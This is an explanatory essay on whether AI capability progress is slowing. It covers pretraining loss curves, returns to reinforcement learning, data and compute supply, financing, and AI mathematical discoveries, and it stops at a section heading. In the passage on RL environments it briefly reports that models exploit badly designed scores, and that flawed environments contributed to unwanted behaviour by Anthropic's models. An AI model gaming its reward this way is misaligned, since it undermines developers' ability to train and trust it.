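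Nobody can infer a model's abilities from its loss alone, though. A commenter in the forum thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* pointed out that scores on a standard text corpus don't explain why a model at 0.80 is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

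Diminishing returns in ability are also hard to define, because ability has no natural unit. A time horizon that doubles every few months grows exponentially if we count hours but linearly if we count doublings. We can avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether progress on a single measure has slowed. Between 2023 and 2025, many people thought progress had slowed.

### The slowdown of 2023 to 2025

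OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, it topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year. No model since has led for much more than three months.

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of their developers' hopes. Sutskever, a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and warned that planned AI laws assumed it would not.

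OpenAI released Orion, its largest model, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times as much as GPT-4o. The reception was lukewarm. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

By then OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it had released a preview of o1, trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Developers could now use extra compute both to do more RL and to let the finished model reason for longer each time someone used it.

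Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates how much pretraining new post-training techniques could save. Most earlier language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. For illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million could produce an equally good model from $20 million of pretraining. These are rough estimates, and the saving varies between benchmarks, but a tenfold saving would make the expense of a larger model harder to justify.

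OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but RL on a large model is slow and takes many experiments, and competitors were catching up. It instead built GPT-5, probably with less training compute than it had used for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including programming and search.

Overall progress in capabilities didn't slow down. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The reports of trouble with pretraining seem to have been accurate, but it was wrong to infer from them that AI was about to stall.

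Some of this progress came from spending more on each answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper from MIT, found that much of the improvement on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. It also found that the price of reaching a given score was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a score that seems too expensive to matter now may be affordable in two years.

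### OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders could only guess how pretraining was going until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict or compress a very large body of data. If so, the pretraining loss is the best single guide to progress. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

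overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of held-out data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as early as 2027.

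*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and slightly less than one at the second. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second. However, the second line is fitted to only part of one year, so it is a poor basis for predicting the next.

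Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier part of the curve was nearly flat. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but its base model was hardly better at prediction, so OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from RL and longer reasoning. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3.

OpenAI's pretraining plateaued and then recovered. The title of Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) is right about 2026, but "still" leaves out nearly three years in which pretraining produced few visible gains.

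Raschka also notes that the chart shows loss by date, and would like to see it by training compute. We can't infer returns to scale from a steep fall over a year without knowing how much more compute OpenAI used. Ordinary scaling could explain the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. Nobody outside OpenAI knows E, the lowest possible loss, for this data. If it is 0.5, the avoidable loss fell from 0.41 to 0.26, which would take about 20 times the compute if Chinchilla's exponents applied and methods stayed the same. If it is 0.6, the fall would take about 80 times the compute. Both figures are possible, since OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI. The loss can therefore fall faster every year even if each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by less than the last. Better methods probably account for some of the fall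 too, in which case OpenAI needed less compute than these estimates.

### Objections to the figures

OpenAI's held-out data came from its own codebase, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample was small. The small sample matters less when comparing models, because they are all tested on the same text and an unusually hard file raises all their losses. The choice of code is a bigger problem because developers have been training their models on more and more code, which would lower the loss on code even if the models got no better at predicting anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection, and also worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

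There is some evidence about the first worry. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of publicly downloadable models on web pages, on code and on a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results were strongly correlated, and Ivanov's main finding was nearly the same whichever set he used. OpenAI's models may differ from these, but measuring on code alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold change of pace.

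A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also distort the curve. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, so the same text contains fewer of them and each is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens, a model that compresses the text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 1.01 per token instead of 0.91, and would look much worse. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. If it didn't, GPT-4o was a better predictor than the chart suggests and the plateau was less flat. The switch would not explain the steep fall in 2026, since it happened two years earlier.

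gw (2026) raises a different objection in *gw's Shortform*, accepting the figures but finding them less surprising. gw argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to where METR's line bends. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for another large run. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

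Some of OpenAI's numbers support gw. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 in February 2025, when OpenAI's other new models were still around 0.90. If we follow only the best model so far, the loss fell by about 0.017 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, then by at least 0.066 a year until November 2026, when OpenAI reported the model at 0.76. The decline still accelerated, but fourfold instead of sevenfold. The rest of METR's bend comes from OpenAI going back to smaller base models after GPT-4.5 and then catching up with GPT-4.5's loss.

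If OpenAI was using up a backlog of ideas and unused computing power, its loss should soon fall more slowly, but if AI systems are speeding up the research, the steep fall could last. Either way, OpenAI's stall in pretraining is no longer one of the best examples for the plateau argument. It had looked like a sign that scaling was exhausted, but it ended when the company trained better base models.

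### Equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic replied to Pachocki in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't measure anything a model gains from RL.

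oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures that Kaplan used as examples. The last column is Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. Much of that gap came from RL, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so its losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but the slopes of the two curves can be.

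The table also helps explain the disappointment with GPT-4.5. It was a better predictor than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so the extra scale had made it more capable. But o1 had already come out and scored higher still, with a base model no better than GPT-4o's. A cheaper way of improving models had overtaken GPT-4.5, and critics mistook this for evidence that scaling had stopped working.

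Kaplan has two other objections to a policy that uses loss as a limit. A company can change its loss figure by changing how it sets up training or formats the test, which is also a reason to be cautious about any company's published curve. Such a limit could also push companies towards RL, which might be more dangerous.

Ivanov estimated how fast reasoning models improve when their base models get no better at prediction. He took 19 publicly downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. For each, he found the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the base model's log-perplexity, corrected for differences between tokenizers. He fitted a formula that predicts the score from the log-perplexity and the release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval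 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall.

If this holds for the leading companies, a complete halt in pretraining would cut their rate of progress roughly in half, which would be a large slowdown but not a stall. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if they could no longer improve their base models and had to rely on other methods. The release date also reflects everything else that changed over those 18 months. Many developers of open models train them on the output of stronger closed models, so some of the improvement may come from a source that isn't available to developers of the strongest models.

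### Returns to reinforcement learning

Even if progress can continue without better pretraining, the cost of scaling RL may limit it. RL was cheap to scale at first because it was a small part of total training compute. When it takes up 1% of the total, tripling it adds only 2% to the cost. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, after which every further increase would be very expensive. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that this pace could not last much more than a year.

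The jump from GPT-4o to o3 was therefore partly a one-time gain. Developers had barely used a method that worked, so they could scale up its use a hundredfold without much affecting their budgets.

Comparing o1 with o3 gives a rough idea of how much further increases in compute help. OpenAI said that it used about ten times as much compute for o3, both for RL training and for reasoning during use. The two models have nearly the same loss, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. On the Epoch index, which uses a similar scale, Epoch AI's data show the best score rising from about 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro that December. The tenfold increase thus gave about as much improvement as four or five months of ordinary progress, which is useful but expensive if the budget is already large.

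Ord was more pessimistic. In October 2025 he compared two curves that OpenAI had published for o1 on a mathematics competition, one for more RL and one for longer reasoning. Both rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, but the RL curve was only about half as steep. A gain that took 100 times as much compute for reasoning would therefore take 10,000 times as much for RL. This is a reason to expect further improvement through RL to require very large amounts of compute. However, the evidence comes from one early model and one kind of test, and better training methods could make the RL curve steeper.

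Khatri and colleagues studied the question more systematically the same month, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. They found that a model's success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute increases:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (K/C)^s).

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and M is the highest rate the training method can reach. C is the compute spent on RL, K is the amount of compute that produces half of the possible gain, and s determines how sudden the rise is. Suppose R₀ is 30%, M is 70% and s is 1. The model reaches 50% when C equals K. Ten times as much compute raises the rate to about 66%, and another tenfold increase raises it only to just under 70%.

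Returns diminish sharply on this curve, but the ceiling can move. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it faster. Starting from a larger model also raised it, and their larger model surpassed the smaller one's best performance with about a sixth as much RL compute. The curve flattens partly because a model has less left to learn from any fixed set of problems as it masters them. A developer can then move on to harder problems, where the curve starts again.

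The effect of model size fits the controlled experiments on small models, because a better base model gives RL more first successes to build on. So pretraining and RL are partly complementary, and a lasting stall in one would eventually hold back the other, though it's uncertain how soon. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

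RL may also help mostly with the kinds of task that developers choose to train on. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration of 2024 in four measures of capability and found it in all but one, an index built from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, with no faster growth after reasoning models arrived. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a situation that recent RL has not focused on. The result suggests that some of the acceleration elsewhere came from training on particular ways of working. Models kept improving on WeirdML at the same pace as before, so the result isn't evidence of a plateau.

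More recent results show no sign that RL has reached its limit. METR's time horizon was doubling faster in November 2026 than in earlier years, more than a year after Epoch AI warned that the growth in RL compute could not last. But OpenAI's base models also improved rapidly in 2026, so the horizon could have kept rising even if returns to RL had already begun to fall. To separate the effect of RL from that of better base models, developers would need to publish how one base model's abilities change as they increase only the RL.

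## Projections of data, computing power and money

Diminishing returns stall AI progress only if developers can't keep multiplying the resources they use. Different forecasters have expected text, chips, electricity or money to run out first. The best-known forecast is about text.

### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens, or roughly 240 trillion English words, of public text written by people that is good enough to train on. The estimate takes into account that models can usefully train on the same text several times. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

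They then projected when a single model's training set would become that large, using two methods. One extended the past growth of training sets. The other forecast how much compute developers would have and calculated the training set that would make the best use of it, at about 20 tokens per weight. Combining the two gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

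The date when the stock of text runs out depends heavily on how developers spend their compute. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so companies with many users train on well over 20 tokens per weight. Meta used about ten times that ratio for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. If developers used five times the 20-token ratio, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundred times it would have run out in 2025.

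In the 2022 version of the projection, high-quality text ran out by 2024. The 2024 version moved that date to 2028 because researchers had raised their estimate of how much existing text was usable. They had found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, which made the estimate about five times larger, and that training on the same text several times did little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. The estimate could easily change by that much again.

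Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue after the text ran out. They estimated that enlarging models without adding text could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. With Chinchilla's constants, a training set of 300 trillion tokens leaves about 0.04 of loss that no increase in model size can remove. They thought progress after 2030 would need new techniques, and expected researchers to find them.

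### Better data and better models

A shortage of text would matter most if data had driven past progress. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

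The 2019 training text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers had trained programs to predict which pages would improve a model. The gains from better data and from a better training recipe were mostly independent, so a developer could have benefited from the data without the recipe.

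The study's main limit is its scale. Its largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that a large commercial model might take. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for big models, which have room to absorb mediocre text as well as good text. They also point out that many improvements in model design were valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that experiments with small models can't measure. The ratio of 12 to 3.7 may therefore be quite different for the leading models.

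*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) ranked data above model design, based on experience in the field. If that ranking holds at full scale, pretraining could stall once developers have filtered the web as well as they can and have no other source of data. Patel and Han raise this possibility but say they have no active reason to expect it.

### Repeated, synthetic and simulated data

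Repeating training data helps only up to a point. Patel and Han cite evidence that training on dozens of passes through a small, strictly filtered collection works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a few passes, so more repetition cannot add much to it.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it reliably improved models only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and programming. A computer can check the text in these domains, and the check supplies information that the model lacked, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. Without a check, a model may only be restating what it learned from people. Developers now use synthetic data widely, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can extend a collection of text before the model performs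 worse, and the companies that know have little reason to publish the answer.

Models can practise on simulated tasks without new human text. These tasks run in reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which are programs that set a model a task, let it act and score the result. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's disclosures. Start-ups now specialise in building environments, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study based on interviews with 18 people at such companies and at AI developers. The supply of environments depends on labour and care, because a model will exploit a badly designed score. 机器之心 reports that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents of unwanted behaviour by Anthropic's models.

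In 2026, the first year of the projected window, the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall several times faster. Any shortage of text that developers face has not yet stopped pretraining from improving.

### Chips, sites and electricity

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, once saw initial signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but the slowdown did not last. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, still estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year. CSET also calculated that a model costing a trillion dollars would pass only 90% of a set of programming problems, though it noted that inventive users of existing models had already beaten its projected scores. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, *AI data centers* and *Data Insights*.

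| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | since 2023 |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
| Electrical power of the largest data center | 2.3-fold | since mid-2024 |
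| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 2023 to 2026 |

Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips only while the leading developers keep taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In its example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. They would have about 80% after five years, or after about three if the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year.

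After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would add chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and companies could train new models with the compute they had.

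Training time may reach its limit sooner. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027. If training time then stopped growing, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

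Announced construction also points to slower growth. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The largest site in Epoch AI's projections is Meta's Hyperion, which would reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site would double about every eleven months, compared with every seven months since 2024. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch AI may not know about every plan and a company can spread one training run over several sites.

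Electricity limits where companies can build data centers. A one-gigawatt site draws as much power as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which calls power a key constraint. Sites of that size take about two years to build. AI computing worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power used by New York State.

Public opposition to data centers is another obstacle. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly every one. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes may block some sites and delay others. But each covers a small area, and Epoch AI's list of projects already includes sites in Portugal and the United Arab Emirates. Statewide restrictions would be a much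 more serious constraint.

### Smaller training runs than expected

Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, so its fivefold trend could be out of date. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many far less.

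According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure covers RL as well as pretraining. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of AI models, noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That matters because Fable 5.2 is the strongest model Anthropic has released. The statement is still surprising because, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic had said that its future models would be much bigger. It told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, this in early 2025, adding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ model.

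If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 alone at almost $10 billion. If all of Colossus 2 could work on the run at that efficiency, the run would take two days. Anthropic's compute budget therefore cannot explain why most of its final training runs stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

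The supply of text probably didn't limit these models either. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion weights for each token. At that size, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train on about 37 trillion tokens, an eighth of the estimated stock.

Kaplan attributes the small runs to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he considers better algorithms the main source of recent gains. He thinks a developer might keep up with the leaders without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Compute can thus limit progress even when no single run is very large.

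### Financing

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. In June 2026 it projected that by the third quarter, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together be investing more than their operations brought in, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck. It quotes an estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a total cost of almost $7 trillion by 2030.

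Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) reached a different conclusion. Anthropic had announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and lenders had since put up nearly all of the money. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips are in use, promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection.

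The arrangement shows that a young company can borrow far more than it earns. But the guarantor is in the same industry as the borrower, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt both at once.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, and Reuters reported worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centers. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Falling share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money, but they do not cancel loans that lenders have already committed. Because a large data center takes about two years to build, a cut in investment at the end of 2026 would reduce the supply of compute mainly from 2028 on. Epoch AI's conclusion that financing is not the immediate limit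 may still hold for 2027, but it is less certain for later years.

### Effective compute

Better methods can make up for slower growth in compute. Researchers combine the two by calculating effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by how much more efficient training has become since some starting date. If compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold. The next table gives the time it takes to grow a thousandfold under different assumptions:

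| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 years |
| None | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 8.5 years |

If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, a sharp fall in the growth of compute would therefore slow progress by less than half, and progress would continue even if compute stopped growing.

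Threefold growth in efficiency a year is a plausible assumption, but estimates vary. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, notes from May 2025, cites growth of 2.5 to 2.8 times a year from Epoch AI's analysis of how well models predict two standard texts. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to 44 over six years, or only about 1.9 times a year, though their small models could not benefit from methods that work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside companies.

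The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen faster than the slower estimates would suggest. *The Price of Progress* cites one analysis that found yearly falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is about 13-fold a year. These falls reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and competition as well as better training, so they cannot simply replace the threefold figure in the calculation. But they show that an ability spreads quickly once somebody has paid to develop it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

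### Whether efficiency depends on compute

The calculation treats compute and efficiency as independent, but some improvements yield large gains only in large training runs. Davidson gives a made-up example in which a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If compute had stayed at the lower level, nobody would have seen much value in the design.

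This can make measured gains too high. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company uses 10²⁵ operations for its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, the company will report that efficiency rose 3.3-fold. But the new methods might be only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale, which is the gain the company would have had without extra compute. At 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold gain with constant compute takes 7.5 years instead of 6.3. Davidson guesses that the real error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

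The historical evidence is less reassuring. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reviews past advances and describes some small tests the team ran. The team found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest improvements, and could not simply have found them in small models and scaled them up. This fits Kaplan's view that experiments are a main use of compute.

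A company with a fixed stock of chips would not necessarily stop improving its AI, because final training runs use only part of its compute and it could move more of the rest to experiments. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered the reverse, a rule that would limit research on making AI more capable to 15% of each company's compute. They roughly estimate that the rule would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. In their forecast, compute sets the speed of research, but there is no point at which research stops.

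Past data cannot show how strong the dependence is, because compute and research staff have grown together for years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds estimates of the returns to this research very uncertain, partly because the measures of effort and results are poor. If growth in efficiency fell to 1.5-fold along with growth in compute, as in the last row of the table, effective compute would take about three times as long to grow a thousandfold as it does in the first row. AI would still be improving, so this would be a plateau only in the sense of a lasting slowdown.

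## Discoveries made by AI systems

Most of the tests so far have answers people already knew. A discovery is better evidence of insight, and in early 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that language models had made any. Cole Wyeth, who writes about the theory of AI, argued online that they had never produced a novel insight. He thought they could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but could not do original research. Abram Demski asked for counterexamples. He found it plausible that some existed, because a model that has learned scattered facts from a huge corpus might be able to draw conclusions nobody has written down.

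The replies offered little evidence. One person cited the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who had asked OpenAI's o1-pro how to keep immune cells from becoming exhausted inside solid tumours. The model suggested that current therapies might exhaust the cells by stimulating them too often. Unutmaz was awed, but the person who cited him admitted lacking the expertise to judge how new the idea was. Others cited one step of a mathematical proof and one step of a chemical synthesis. Wyeth answered that the researchers could have filled in the mathematical step themselves, and that the chemistry might be luck, since models suggest many ideas and people mostly report the ones that worked.

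In the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern tried to explain why models had made few discoveries. A person's mind wanders between tasks and sometimes connects two things that had seemed unrelated, whereas a model stops when it has answered the question. Gwern proposed a loop in which a program picks pairs of concepts, asks a model to look for a connection, has a critic discard the uninteresting ones, and saves the rest for later rounds to build on. Nearly all pairs would yield nothing useful, so each good idea would be expensive. If Gwern was right, models had made few discoveries because people used them to answer questions cheaply, and spending much more on search might change that.

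### What to check

A result that was already in the training data is not a discovery. That possibility is easiest to rule out when a problem has been open for decades and many people have looked for the answer, although a solution can go unnoticed in an old paper.

The human contribution is harder to establish. Somebody may have suggested the decisive step or steered the model away from dead ends. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) points out that even when the prompt is generic, experts may have chosen the problem, designed the training or checked the answer.

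A result can also be new without containing a new concept. In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* described AI's successes in science up to then, including DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, as essentially computational. It suggested that better evidence of understanding would be an idea that people can grasp once it is explained, and then build on, such as August Kekulé's realisation that the benzene molecule is a ring. It predicted years of argument over how much credit models deserved.

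### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve a month earlier. A person gives it a starting program and a second program that scores results. A language model proposes changes to the starting program, and a computer runs and scores each new version. The system keeps the best versions and gives them to the model as the basis for more changes. AlphaEvolve resembles Gwern's loop, except that the critic is an exact scoring rule and a person has chosen the goal.

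AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and the previous record of 49 dated from 1969. Anyone can check the new method by multiplying out its formulas. Mathematicians later tried the system on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known answers to 23 and matched them on 36, work that might have taken an expert months.

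These results were new, but they fit RAND's description of computational discoveries. AlphaEvolve can produce a construction that scores well without any understanding of why it works. It also requires problems where a computer can measure small improvements in an answer. Most famous conjectures aren't like that, since an almost complete proof may be worthless.

### Unit distances and the Fourier transform

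On May 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and considers it innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People substantially improved the result within weeks, so the proof evidently gave them something to build on.

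OpenAI's next results, published in October 2026, included AI-generated algorithms for computing Fourier transforms and multiplying large whole numbers. A Fourier transform converts *n* samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of *n* frequencies. The obvious calculation takes about *n*² steps. The fast Fourier transform, in use since the 1960s, takes about *n* log *n*, which for a million samples is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. The new algorithms, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, do slightly better than *n* log *n* on both tasks. David Harvey, an expert on multiplication algorithms, noted that mathematicians had widely believed *n* log *n* to be the best possible for multiplication.

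On November 24, OpenAI settled the question for the transform in the standard model, where each step adds fixed multiples of two earlier values. The transform needs about *n*√(log *n*) steps. For a million samples, this reduces the factor of 20 to about 4.5, although the formula omits a constant that could cancel the gain in practice. Andreas Maier reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

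No model could have recalled a multiplication algorithm that experts thought could not exist. Proving the lower bound, that no possible circuit can beat *n*√(log *n*), also goes beyond what AlphaEvolve does. Trying candidates and scoring them could never establish a claim about every circuit, so the model had to find a reason that applies to all of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

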